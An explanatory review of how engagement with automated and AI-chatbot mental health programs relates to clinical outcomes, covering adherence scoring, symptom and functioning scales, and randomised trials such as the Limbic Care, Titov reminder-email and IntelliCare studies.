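# When adherence rises but patients do not improve: engagement and outcomes in automated mental health care

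## What adherence scores and outcome scales measure

An AI care system is software that delivers therapeutic content or conversation with little or no involvement from a clinician. Developers, health services and researchers often judge these systems by engagement, meaning any recorded use, such as opens, minutes, messages or completed activities. But engagement can be higher without faster recovery. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) found that people with a chatbot app opened it 2.4 times as often as a comparison group opened a digital workbook of the same exercises, while anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

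Adherence can rise without patients improving partly because adherence scores and outcome scales measure different things. Engagement is a process measure, which clinicians or researchers track during treatment as a sign of whether it is working. The outcome is the change that people seek treatment for, here in symptoms or daily functioning. A usage log covers only the early steps between opening an app and getting back to work.

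### CBT and its homework

Most automated programs teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy for depression, anxiety and many other conditions. It is based on the idea that habits of thought and learned responses shape emotion and behaviour, so people can change how they feel by changing what they think and do in difficult situations. According to the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, a course usually consists of 6 to 20 weekly or fortnightly sessions, taken with a therapist, in a group, from a self-help book or through an online program.

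Therapists set homework because an hour a week is little time to change a habit. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxious and Depressed Youth* explains that a patient starts learning a new skill in the session, then has to practise it in the situations that cause trouble before it carries over into ordinary life. Someone who avoids friends because "they find me boring" might write the thought down, look for evidence against it, arrange to meet one friend and note what happened.

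*Supporting Homework Compliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Tang and Kreindler, 2017) sorts homework into reading about the condition, self-assessment such as a thought record, and exercises specific to a disorder, such as looking at pictures of spiders to treat a fear of them. Aaron Beck, who created CBT, stressed that patients should finish these assignments, but many do not. The practitioner surveys it cites put non-adherence among adults at roughly 20% to 50%. Therapists have therefore long been concerned with homework completion, the share or number of assigned exercises that a person records as done, and software made it easy to count.

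### Forms of automated care

Research on internet CBT began in the early 2000s with web courses. A web course presents lessons in a fixed order, so its use is naturally measured in finished lessons. Smartphone apps add notifications, offline access and data from the phone's sensors. According to *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025), app trials therefore often report opens, session length and frequency of activity as well as finished modules, although the two formats have grown more alike now that many web courses also run on phones.

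Chatbots deliver similar material as dialogue. In a scripted chatbot, designers write the replies in advance, and the user's answers determine which ones appear. A chatbot built on a large language model composes its replies during the conversation. Limbic Care, the app in the trial by McFadyen and colleagues, combines open conversation for emotional support, CBT exercises in dialogue form, and guided sessions that end in a recommended exercise. Separate classifiers check the user's messages for signs of crisis and the model's replies for clinical suitability. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a hybrid, a self-guided web course with automated feedback. Adherence is harder to measure in open conversation than in a course, because there is no last lesson to complete and it is hard to say how many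 messages a person ought to send.

All of these programs can run with or without human guidance. A therapist or trained volunteer typically writes or telephones to encourage the user and answer questions. Completion rates are much higher with guidance. In *Adherence to Internet-Based and Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*, van Ballegooijen, Cuijpers and colleagues (2014) cite an earlier review of computerised treatments in which 72% of people finished with a therapist's support, about 65% with administrative support and 26% with none. But those figures come from different trials with different participants. In one trial that compared guided and unguided versions of the same course, the differences in adherence and clinical effect were small to moderate and not statistically significant, perhaps because the trial was too small to detect them.

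### From access to better functioning

The case for raising engagement assumes a sequence in which a person gets access to the program, uses it, practises a skill from it in daily life, has fewer symptoms as a result, and then manages better at work, at home and with other people.

Logs record access and use well. *Defining and Measuring Engagement and Adherence in Digital Mental Health Interventions* reports that some researchers count downloads as engagement, though a download doesn't show that anyone used the program. Logs miss most practice in daily life. A completed worksheet shows that someone typed into it, but not whether that person faced the feared situation. The data include symptoms and functioning only when the user answers a questionnaire about them.

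*Patients' Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes* found no association between homework and improvement in depression. One explanation given in the paper is that a count of finished assignments does not measure how well patients practised or how far the skills became part of their lives. Another is that nearly everyone did at least one assignment a week, which may have been enough.

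Usage logs can also understate how much people benefit. Smith, Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health*, list good reasons for stopping. A person may have absorbed the lesson and be using it away from the screen, may have found other help, or may have recovered. Researchers use the term "e-attainment" for leaving because one has met one's own goals. All of these people look the same in a usage log as those who lost hope and quit.

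### How to build an adherence score

Adherence is use measured against an intended amount, such as lessons completed out of lessons assigned. The idea comes from medicine, where a prescription sets the intended amount and dose-response studies usually support it. *Clarifying the Concept of Adherence to eHealth Technology* (Sieverink, Kelders and van Gemert-Pijnen, 2017) argues that a proper score for software needs a measurement of what each person did, a statement of how much use the designers intended, and a justification for that amount from evidence, theory or argument.

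Of the 62 studies that Sieverink and colleagues reviewed, 34 set no intended amount of use and treated more use as better, so what they called "adherence" was only engagement. Another 23 set a threshold without justifying it. Only five gave a justification, and one of these required 66% of the program because earlier studies had suggested that this was a therapeutic dose. Later research has not settled how to define or measure adherence. *Understanding Adherence to Digital Health Technologies* counts 22 studies that gave no clear definition or measure, and Linardon and colleagues found more than 40 engagement metrics in 28 app trials.

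In this invented example, the choice of adherence measure determines which patient appears more adherent. A seven-week course assigns seven lessons and asks for a worksheet entry on two days of each week, for a total of 14 entries. Ana opens five lessons and finishes three. She makes 20 entries, 15 of them in one evening and the other five on five separate days. Ben opens and finishes four lessons and makes eight entries on eight different days.

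| Score | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons opened, out of 7 assigned | 71% | 57% |
| Lessons finished, out of 7 assigned | 43% | 57% |
| Worksheet entries, out of 14 assigned | 143% | 57% |
| Days with an entry, out of 14 assigned | 43% | 57% |

Ana is the more adherent user if we count lessons opened or entries made, but the less adherent if we count lessons finished or days of practice. All four calculations are correct, so choosing among them requires a view about how the therapy works. If the benefit comes from repeated practice in varied situations, days with an entry is the more sensible score, and Ana's busy evening should count for little. The count of 15 would be the same whether that evening was a crisis, an attempt to catch up or careless clicking.

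An adherence score depends on the denominator as well as the behaviour. If the analyst divides finished lessons by opened lessons instead of by all seven, Ana rises from 43% to 60% and Ben from 57% to 100%. The result also depends on any threshold the analyst sets. If "adherent" means finishing half the lessons, Ben qualifies and Ana does not. At three lessons both qualify, and at 80% neither does. Any threshold also discards information. If it is set at full completion, someone who finishes six of the seven lessons is grouped with someone who finishes none.

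Completion rates also depend on whether they count people who never log in. If 100 people receive the course, 30 never open it and 42 finish, completion is 42% of everyone who received it, or 60% of those who started. Real programs show similar gaps. In *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults*, an average of 48% of the people services screened started treatment, compared with 73% of those they accepted, although the two averages rest on partly different studies.

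van Ballegooijen and colleagues argue for keeping the non-starters in the denominator, and they take their reason from trial design. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone as randomised, whether or not they used what they were given, because dropping people after randomisation can make the groups unlike each other.

Their own meta-analysis shows how the choice of score can determine the result of a comparison. They pooled 26 treatment groups, 12 in guided internet CBT for depression and 14 in face-to-face CBT. People completed a similar average share of sessions in both formats, 80.8% online and 83.9% in person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 65.1% of people completed the whole treatment online, compared with 84.7% in person.

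The people who left early account for much of this. On average, they had completed 42.1% of the program online but only 24.5% in person. However, the online courses had only 5 to 10 sessions, while the face-to-face treatments had 12 to 28. In a seven-lesson course, 42% is about three lessons, and in a 16-session treatment, 24.5% is about four sessions. Leaving after three or four sessions therefore lowers the online average much less than the in-person average. Also, no trial in the set tested both formats, and some face-to-face studies counted patients as completers after only a substantial part of the treatment, which may have made in-person therapy look better.

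### Uptake, adherence and attrition in app trials

The current benchmark for apps is a meta-analysis of 79 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety, published by Claudia Liu and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry* in November 2025. *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that 92% of participants opened their app at least once, 62% completed the minimum their trial required, and 19% missed the final assessment.

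These three percentages rest on different amounts of evidence. According to HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025), the trials included 92 groups of participants who received an app. The uptake figure draws on 56 of these groups and the adherence figure on only 21. Researchers may have been less likely to report adherence when it was poor, in which case 62% is too high. Trials also defined adherence differently. The Mental Elf's *Engagement with digital mental health interventions remains poorly understood* reports 58.7% adherence in the 13 trials that counted people as adherent only if they finished every module.

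Results also vary widely around these averages. AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025) gives 95% prediction intervals, the ranges in which the results of a new, similar trial should usually fall. The interval is 48% to 99% for uptake and 2% to 68% for attrition at the end of treatment.

Attrition in this meta-analysis means failing to complete the outcome assessments. A person can abandon an app in the first week and still answer every questionnaire, or keep using the app and skip the questionnaires. If people who are doing badly stop answering, the remaining answers make the app look better than it is. Attrition had risen to 28% by follow-up. It was lower in trials with reminders or human contact, and 78.5% of the trials included some human contact.

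That last figure is one reason to doubt that these rates carry over to ordinary use, where no research team contacts users. Smith and colleagues cite a review of unguided programs in which the median usage rate in trials was about four times the rate among the public afterwards. Linardon and colleagues cite 30-day retention as low as 3% for popular mental health apps.

### What the outcome scales measure

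The questionnaires that participants miss or complete are mostly short self-report scales. The PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams describe in *The PHQ-9*, measures depression. Patients score each of the nine diagnostic criteria for depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day") over the past two weeks. One item reads "Little interest or pleasure in doing things". Totals run from 0 to 27, with higher scores indicating worse symptoms. Mild symptoms start at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way with seven items, including one about feeling nervous, anxious or on edge. Its totals run from 0 to 21, with cut-offs at 5, 10 and 15.

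The significance of a change of a few points depends on the standard used. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention* describes two for the PHQ-9. The stricter requires the score to halve and to end below 10, and the more liberal requires a fall of five points. A patient who goes from 14 to 9 meets the liberal standard but not the strict one.

In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 patients in British primary care four times, two weeks apart, and asked each time whether they felt better, the same or worse. A fall of about two points on the PHQ-9 best separated those who felt better from those who felt the same, and the GAD-7 threshold was one or two points. A patient's PHQ-9 score falls two points if their answers on two items each move from "nearly every day" to "more than half the days". Among patients with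 moderate symptoms, those who felt better had dropped by about a fifth on the PHQ-9 and a quarter on the GAD-7. The scales worked less well for people with mild symptoms, among whom only about a third of those who said they felt better had a fall larger than the threshold.

Patients who reported feeling the same also had somewhat lower scores at the next interview, so a falling average among app users does not show that the app had an effect unless there is a comparison group. The thresholds also describe change within one person, while a trial usually reports the difference between two group averages. A one-point difference could mean that everybody improved by one extra point, which few would notice, or that one person in five improved by five extra points.

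The Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS) measures functioning. The NHS Data Dictionary's *Work and Social Adjustment Scale* lists its five items as work, home management, social leisure, private leisure and close relationships. Patients rate how much their condition impairs each one from 0 to 8, so the total runs from 0 to 40, with higher scores meaning worse impairment. The close relationships item, for example, covers "my ability to form and maintain close relationships with others" in the *WSAS Assessment Questionnaire* (2024), a form from Quebec's health ministry (MSSS). Greenspace Health's *Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS)* quotes the scale's developers, who associate scores below 10 with people who have no clinical disorder and scores above 20 with moderately severe illness or worse.

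Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, an American rehabilitation centre that catalogues such instruments, lists eight points as the smallest important difference on the Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS), based on a study of 4,835 people. The same study implies that one person's score has to change by almost 11 points before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. A patient's functioning can therefore improve by an important amount even though the change in score can't be reliably distinguished from measurement error. Averages over large groups are less affected by this error.

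Symptoms and functioning can change separately, even when both are measured accurately. The PHQ-9 measures how often a person has problems such as low mood or poor sleep, and the WSAS measures what the person can still do. Someone may sleep better and feel less hopeless within weeks but remain out of work, because jobs and friendships take longer to rebuild and depend on other people. Someone else may return to the office while still anxious every morning. CBT for anxiety often has patients face what they fear before the fear has gone, so for a while they may do more even though their GAD-7 scores hardly change. A trial that reports only symptoms therefore doesn't test whether functioning improved.

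### Three patterns of engagement and outcome

Comparing a use score with an outcome scale can show three patterns that matter for judging an AI care system. Engagement and outcomes may improve together, as the chain from access to functioning would predict. Engagement may rise while outcomes stay level, which researchers have documented well, including in randomised trials. Engagement may also rise while outcomes worsen, which could plausibly happen in several ways, but there is much less evidence that it does.

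Outcomes can be "level" or "worse" only in comparison with something else. In the trial by McFadyen and colleagues, they were level in that the app group improved about as much as the workbook group. The workbook was an active control, meaning a plausible alternative intervention rather than a waiting list or nothing, and both groups had fewer symptoms at the end than at the start. A group can also improve during a study and still do worse than it would have done with other care.

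## What happened when trials raised engagement

People who use a program most may be more motivated, less ill or less busy than those who stop, and any of these differences could explain why they recover faster. To test whether use itself helps, researchers can randomly assign people to two versions of a program, one of which adds something that should make people use it more, such as reminder emails, a coach or a conversational format. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so if using the program helps, the group that uses it more should improve more.

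Such a trial tests the effect of engagement only if the addition raises use. The addition should also affect symptoms only by raising use, which is harder to arrange. A warm email may bring someone back to a lesson, but it may also comfort them, so they could feel better even if the lesson did nothing.

The size of the rise matters too, because the expected benefit is proportional to the extra use. If an hour with an app lowered a patient's depression score by one point, reminders that added 15 minutes would lower it by a quarter of a point, and a trial would need thousands of participants to detect that.

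### The Limbic Care trial

Among trials of generative AI systems, the one by McFadyen and colleagues comes closest to this design. They recruited 540 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants scored at least 7 on the GAD-7 or at least 9 on the PHQ-9, and none was seeing a therapist. The researchers randomly assigned 322 of them to the Limbic Care app and 218 to a digital workbook, and later excluded nine people in the workbook group who had seen both.

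Each participant chose a course on worry, low mood or sleep. The app and the workbook covered the same lessons and exercises in the same order. Workbook users read text and filled in blank boxes, while app users worked through the exercises in conversation and could also use the app's open chat and guided sessions. The researchers encouraged both groups to use their material four times a week for six weeks. They paid participants for answering weekly questionnaires and told them that payment did not depend on using the material.

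The app greatly increased engagement. On average, people opened it 9.6 times over the six weeks and spent 60.7 minutes in it, compared with 3.9 opens and 15.9 minutes for the workbook. Use fell in both groups, but proportionally less with the app, where average opens went from 2.9 in the first week to 1.0 in the sixth, compared with 1.8 to 0.2 for the workbook. Measured against four uses a week, or 24 in total, average adherence was about 40% with the app and 16% with the workbook.

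Symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. GAD-7 scores dropped 2.46 points in the app group and 3.13 in the workbook group, and PHQ-9 scores dropped 2.67 and 2.68. Functioning (WSAS) and sleep also improved at similar rates. App users rated their material as easier to use and more personal than workbook users did, and felt more motivated to use it, but they did not rate it as more useful or satisfying.

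The extra use did no visible harm either. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported an adverse event, which could be any new physical or mental health problem, and none met the standard for serious.

### How firm the finding of no difference is

The trial was large enough to rule out all but small differences. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference in weekly change reach at most 0.13 points on the GAD-7 and 0.15 on the PHQ-9. Over six weeks, these limits add up to less than one point on either scale, in either direction. On the WSAS, the six-week limit is about 1.5 points, compared with a smallest important difference of eight points.

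McFadyen and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The data were about six times as probable under a model with no difference between the groups as under a model that allowed one, for both anxiety and depression, and 5.7 times as probable for functioning. Statisticians usually call Bayes factors of this size moderate evidence. The researchers added this analysis after the fact, and it covers only the 414 people with scores from the final week.

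The researchers planned a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. They then analysed it as a superiority trial, which tests whether one treatment is better. Because failing to find superiority does not prove that two treatments are equal, the confidence intervals matter more here than the non-significant results.

The researchers had some reason to expect a benefit. They planned the size of the trial around a GAD-7 difference of 0.8 points, which came from the records of 240 patients having CBT in a British health service. Some of those patients had chosen to install Limbic Care, and others had never logged in. When the trial assigned the app at random, no such advantage appeared. However, the comparison had also changed, because people without the app now had a workbook.

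The trial's workbook group began with more anxiety than the app group, averaging 10.13 on the GAD-7 against 9.15. High scores tend to fall further even without treatment, which may explain the workbook group's larger raw drop. Subtracting each group's average drop puts their final scores at about 7.0 and 6.7, so the result is not good evidence that the workbook worked better than the app.

The study has authors who work for Limbic, which makes the app, and Limbic's in-house therapists wrote the workbook. A company in that position might be tempted to make the workbook dull. A dull workbook could have widened the gap in use, but it would favour the app, so it can't easily explain why symptoms improved equally. Participants also knew which version they had, and enthusiasm for a new AI app would have favoured the app too.

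Twenty-one workbook users printed their copy at some point, and nobody could track what they did on paper. This probably matters little for the average number of minutes, because each of the 21 would have had to spend more than seven hours with the printout to close the gap.

A change in the primary measure of engagement matters more. The researchers had registered a plan to compare how much of the therapy people completed, but they couldn't track individual workbook pages well enough to infer which exercises people had done, so they compared time spent instead. An exercise takes longer as a conversation than as a page of text, and some app time went on open chat without exercises. So although the app group spent 3.8 times as long with its material, nobody knows whether it did even twice as much therapy.

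An hour over six weeks is also not much, about the length of one therapy session. The trial raised engagement from very low to low, so we can't infer from it what would happen if people used such an app for an hour every week.

### Heavier users and guided sessions

McFadyen and colleagues split each group in half by how much time people spent with their material. The half that spent more time improved faster, by about 0.15 points a week on both symptom scales, or nearly one point over the six weeks. The pattern was similar for the app and the workbook.

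They take this as a sign that the material helped, because if scores had merely drifted back towards normal, use and improvement should have been unrelated. But people who are already recovering, or who are more determined to recover, may also be more likely to keep using a program. The randomised comparison fits that explanation better. If extra minutes had produced the gain, the app group should have improved more than the comparison group, since it averaged 45 more minutes of use.

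The researchers divided each group into heavy and light users at its own median, so 20 minutes could count as heavy use of the workbook but light use of the app. Faster improvement was therefore associated with using the material more than others in the same group did.

The researchers then counted each person's guided sessions, lessons, CBT exercises and open-chat messages, and tested each count against anxiety, depression, functioning and sleep. People who did more guided sessions had larger improvements in anxiety and functioning, though not in depression. Neither the number of open-chat messages nor the number of completed CBT exercises, the app's closest equivalent to homework completion, had a significant relationship with any of the four outcomes.

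The finding on guided sessions justifies another trial, but not much more. Four features were each tested against four outcomes, and about one of those 16 tests would be expected to reach significance by chance. The two positive results had p-values of 0.006 and 0.007. Neither would pass a simple correction for 16 tests, which would lower the significance threshold to 0.003.

Another comparison included 94 people who had used guided sessions and 90 who had made a minimum use of the workbook. Anxiety, depression and sleep improved at similar rates in both groups. Functioning improved faster in the guided-session group, by about two WSAS points over six weeks, even after adjusting for total time. But people chose whether to start a guided session, and those who did may already have been more willing to work on a problem.

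### Why the extra use may not have helped

McFadyen and colleagues consider whether both groups improved for reasons unrelated to the material, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect or the tendency of high scores to fall on a second measurement. They doubt it, partly because scores fell by more than they usually do in waiting-list groups. But those waiting-list groups come from other studies with other participants, and this trial had none of its own, so it remains possible that neither 16 minutes nor an hour with the material helped anyone much.

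The researchers prefer the explanation that nobody told participants which features to use, so they were free to spend their time in open chat, which may be pleasant without being therapeutic. In support, they cite an observational study of the same app in group therapy, Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*. Clinicians in that study pointed patients to relevant content every week, and patients who had the app did better. However, the study did not assign the app at random, so it has the same weakness as the guided-session analysis. The researchers propose testing their explanation directly by giving everyone the app and randomly assigning access to guided sessions.

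Another possible explanation is that most of the benefit comes early. Someone may learn how a thought record works in a few minutes, from either format, and then practise away from the screen, in which case more time in the app would add little. This would fit the small dose, the shared curriculum and the similar results, but the trial did not record such practice, so it can't confirm this or rule it out.

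### Other chatbot trials

Therabot, another generative AI chatbot, appeared to produce the opposite result. In a 2025 trial of 210 people with depression, anxiety and related problems, Heinz and colleagues compared a month of Therabot with a waiting list. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health, cites the trial among its evidence that such systems reduce symptoms in the short term.

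Engagement and outcomes rose together in the Therabot trial, but the trial compared people who had a chatbot with people on a waiting list. People on a waiting list lack the program as well as the attention and hope that come with starting one. The result supports offering Therabot rather than nothing, but it doesn't show that people would gain from using it more. Both groups in the Limbic Care trial improved by two to three points, so that app might also have looked effective compared with a waiting list.

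In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) followed three groups, totaling 147 adults, for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, a chatbot built around a short, goal-oriented talking therapy, and was asked to do nine sessions. Another held nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT, talking to it as if it were a therapist. The third group received no intervention.

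In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed the whole plan, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group. Yet depression improved by a similar amount in both. Compared with no treatment, PHQ-9 scores fell by an extra 2.67 points with ChatMind and 2.47 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or impairment from depression.

This result supports only limited conclusions. Kuta and colleagues tracked ChatMind sessions through a code that each person entered, but relied on ChatGPT users to confirm every week that they had done their conversations, so the 62% may be too high. The confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from about 2.6 PHQ-9 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, so there could still be a difference that patients would notice. The chatbots also differ in content. If ChatMind's sessions were better but fewer people finished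 them, the two groups could have similar outcomes even though adherence mattered.

### Reminder emails

Trials of reminders are a cleaner test, because both groups get the same course. In *Improving Adherence and Clinical Outcomes in Self-Guided Internet Treatment*, Titov, Dear and colleagues (2013) tested a web course of five lessons over eight weeks in Australian adults with anxiety or depression. One hundred people got the course with automated emails, 106 got it without them, and 51 were on a waiting list.

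The emails arrived at least twice a week. Some went out when a person finished a lesson or left one unread for seven days. Others came at points where people tend to struggle, such as the weeks when the course introduces facing feared situations. The emails used the person's first name, praised progress and explained that improvement takes steady practice.

The emails raised adherence. In the email group, 58% read all five lessons in time, while 36% of those without emails did. In the email group, 11% gave up before finishing the third lesson, compared with 34% of the others.

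Both treated groups improved more than the waiting list, but their final scores did not differ significantly from each other. The email group's scores fell further, by 4.9 points against 3.5 on the PHQ-9 and 5.1 against 3.6 on the GAD-7, but they had also started slightly higher on both scales. The final scores differed by 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations, with confidence intervals reaching 0.41 and 0.47. A modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, so this finding of no difference is much less firm than the one for Limbic Care.

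The emails benefited people who began above the clinical cut-off for both anxiety and depression. In this subgroup, 57% of those who received emails finished the course, compared with 30% of those who did not. The email group also had lower symptom scores at the end, by 0.56 standard deviations for depression and 0.65 for anxiety. The researchers had predicted that emails would help people with worse symptoms most, which makes this result more credible than one from a subgroup picked out afterwards.

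The gain did not last. Titov, Dear and colleagues (2014) followed the same people for a year and reported the results in a second paper. They counted 114 people in the subgroup, compared with 93 in the first paper's symptom analysis, and with the larger number the differences at the end of treatment fell to 0.38 and 0.50. At 12 months the differences were 0.00 and 0.06.

The gap in adherence had also narrowed, because the course stayed online and people who got no emails kept reading it. By then 68% of the email group and 59% of the others had finished, a difference that could be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that emails got people through the lessons sooner, which helped those with the worst symptoms feel better sooner. For someone who is badly depressed, getting relief several months earlier is worthwhile. But the emails may also have helped directly, since they offered encouragement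 and advice about practice as well as reminders, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

### Recommendations and coaching

IntelliCare is a set of 12 small apps, each built around one technique, such as challenging a thought or planning an activity. Most take less than 30 seconds to use. *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2019) tested two ways of keeping people engaged with the apps over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 301 participants to have a human coach or not, and separately to get a weekly automated suggestion to try another app or not. This factorial design lets researchers estimate the effect of each addition using everyone in the trial.

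The suggestions increased app use, with a median of 232 sessions among people who received them and 202 among those who did not. Depression also improved more over time in the group that received suggestions, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

By the end of treatment, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen 5.5 points with suggestions and 5.3 without. Six months later, the group without suggestions had the slightly lower average. These averages don't appear to show the large effect on depression that Mohr and colleagues describe.

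One should expect the extra use to have only a small effect. Across the whole trial, each additional session was associated with a final PHQ-9 score about 0.01 points lower. Even if that association were entirely causal, 30 more sessions would lower the score by only about 0.3 points. A statistically significant increase in use can still be far too small to matter to a patient.

Coaching began with a phone call of 30 to 45 minutes, followed by two or three text messages a week. People with a coach tried more of the apps than people without one (a median of 11 against 7) but had no more sessions (215 against 218). Their anxiety still fell further, by 5.3 points against 4.4. Their depression also fell further, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

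Judged by session counts, coaching did not appear to raise engagement, but it may still have helped people. Perhaps trying more techniques helped them find one that suited them. Coaches also encouraged people to apply the skills in daily life, which session counts would not capture, and some may have felt better simply because someone was in touch. The evidence that either addition had an effect is weak, because p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 would not remain significant after correcting for testing two additions on two scales. Slightly more people in the coached groups also dropped out of the study.

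Coaching does sometimes increase use. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating a Manualized TeleCoaching Protocol for Improving Adherence* (Mohr, Duffecy and colleagues, 2013), it raised the number of days on which patients logged in to a web program for depression. Use of the IntelliCare apps may have had less room to rise, because people were already opening them about four times a day.

### Automated support and persuasive design

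Some attempts to raise engagement fail. *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood* (Amarti, Ciharova and colleagues, 2025) tested automated support added to a four-week web course that encourages people to do more enjoyable activities. One group of 35 had a virtual coach, an animated character that gave feedback on exercises and asked questions meant to strengthen motivation. Another 35 got motivational phone messages, chosen by software that learned which kind each person responded to. The remaining 36 had the course alone.

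Across the trial, people visited an average of 23 of the 55 pages and completed 50 of the 84 requested mood ratings. Neither kind of support detectably changed either figure, and depression did not change significantly over the four weeks. Since use did not rise, the trial cannot show whether raising it would have helped.

The support may have failed partly because it could not help people who never started. The virtual coach appeared only after someone had logged in, and the messages reached only people who had installed the phone app. The participants also had mild symptoms and were already well motivated. With about 35 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect. Amarti and colleagues cite two earlier trials in which automated help did raise completion. Motivational exercises raised it from 56% to 75% in a course for social anxiety, and a chatbot raised it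 from 19% to 35% among employees with mild depression.

Other trials set out mainly to change what people click on. In *Nudges and Prompts Increase Engagement in Self-Guided Digital Health Treatment* (2024), van Mierlo, Rondina and Fournier primarily asked whether members of online courses for anxiety and depression would click on tips and a to-do checklist. This is useful for designers to know, but measuring clicks doesn't test any of the later steps towards recovery.

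Persuasive design uses software techniques such as reminders, rewards, praise and personalised content to influence what people do. If these techniques reliably raised engagement and engagement reliably brought recovery, apps with more of them should work better. Valentine, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs*, looked for that pattern in trials of mental health apps with more than 16,000 participants in total. They checked each app for 28 techniques and found between 1 and 12, most often five. Just over half of the apps sent reminders, and a quarter gave rewards.

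The apps helped by an average of 0.43 standard deviations compared with control groups, but this effect did not clearly vary with the number of persuasive techniques they used. Each additional technique was associated with a change of 0.01 standard deviations in the effect (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.05).

The evidence on engagement is much weaker. The trials measured it in so many ways that Valentine and colleagues could compare only 17 of them, using the share of people who completed the program. Completion was not significantly related to either the number of techniques or how well the app worked. With so few trials, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

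This is also a comparison between trials, and nobody assigned the techniques at random. Developers may add more of them to apps for people who are hard to engage, which would hide a benefit. Valentine and colleagues had to identify each app's techniques from published descriptions, and they counted reminders the same way whether they were well timed or a nuisance. Earlier reviews they cite disagree. One linked features that help a program communicate with its users to better adherence, and another found lower completion in apps with more persuasive techniques. Adding features does not reliably increase use or improve health, though a particular feature may still work in a particular app.

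The table lists the individual trials with what changed in each.

| Trial | Change in engagement | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues: AI app against workbook | 9.6 against 3.9 opens; 61 against 16 minutes | No difference in anxiety, depression or functioning |
| Heinz and colleagues: Therabot against waiting list | A month's access against none | Fewer symptoms with the chatbot |
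| Kuta and colleagues: ChatGPT against ChatMind | 62% against 39% completed all sessions | No significant difference, but wide uncertainty |
| Titov and colleagues: emails against none, end of course | 58% against 36% finished | No significant difference overall; fewer symptoms in people with both anxiety and depression |
| Titov and colleagues: the same groups after 12 months | 68% against 59% finished, not significant | No difference, overall or in that subgroup |
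| Mohr and colleagues: app suggestions against none | 232 against 202 sessions | Slightly better for depression, no difference for anxiety |
| Mohr and colleagues: coaching against none | 11 against 7 apps tried; sessions level | Better for anxiety; difference in depression not significant |
| Amarti and colleagues: automated support against none | No detectable difference | No significant change in depression across the trial |

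## Why people who use a program more also tend to improve more

Among people who have the same program, those who use it most usually improve slightly more than the rest. In most studies, people decide for themselves how much to use a program, so there are several possible explanations for this link besides greater use causing the improvement. The link therefore may not conflict with the trials in which researchers raised use and symptoms fell no faster.

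### How strong the correlation is

Linardon and colleagues looked for randomised trials of depression and anxiety apps that compared recorded use with change in symptoms. They found 28, of which 13 gave enough data to pool. The correlation between use and improvement was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Several other trials reported only that the relationship was not significant. Counting each of their correlations as zero lowered the estimate to 0.11.

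Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in improvement that goes along with variation in use. For 0.16 the share is 2.6%, so more than 97% of the variation in how much people improved was unrelated to how much they used the app. Put another way, if we picked two users at random, the heavier user would have improved more about 55% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. (This assumes that use and improvement both follow a bell curve.)

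Most of the tested associations between use and improvement were not significant. Across all conditions, 16 of 89 were significant, including 9 of 42 for depression and 2 of 29 for generalised anxiety. The article's text gives smaller totals in places because it counts only the non-significant tests. Heavier users did not improve significantly less in any test.

Chance alone would produce about two significant positive results in 89 tests, so the relationship is probably real. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.16 takes about 300 people, and most of the app groups had fewer than 100, so many trials would have missed it. But more than half the trials tested several measures of use, often chosen after the data were collected. Some researchers who found no relationship may not have reported looking for one. If so, even 0.11 could be too high.

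The data are too limited to show which kind of use is most closely linked to improvement. The correlation was 0.19 for completed activities, 0.17 for time in the app and 0.12 for the number of sessions, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. In a group of trials that mostly tested web courses, the correlation between completed modules and improvement was higher, at about 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in outcomes. That may be because finishing a module takes more effort than opening an app, but the trials also covered different conditions and programs.

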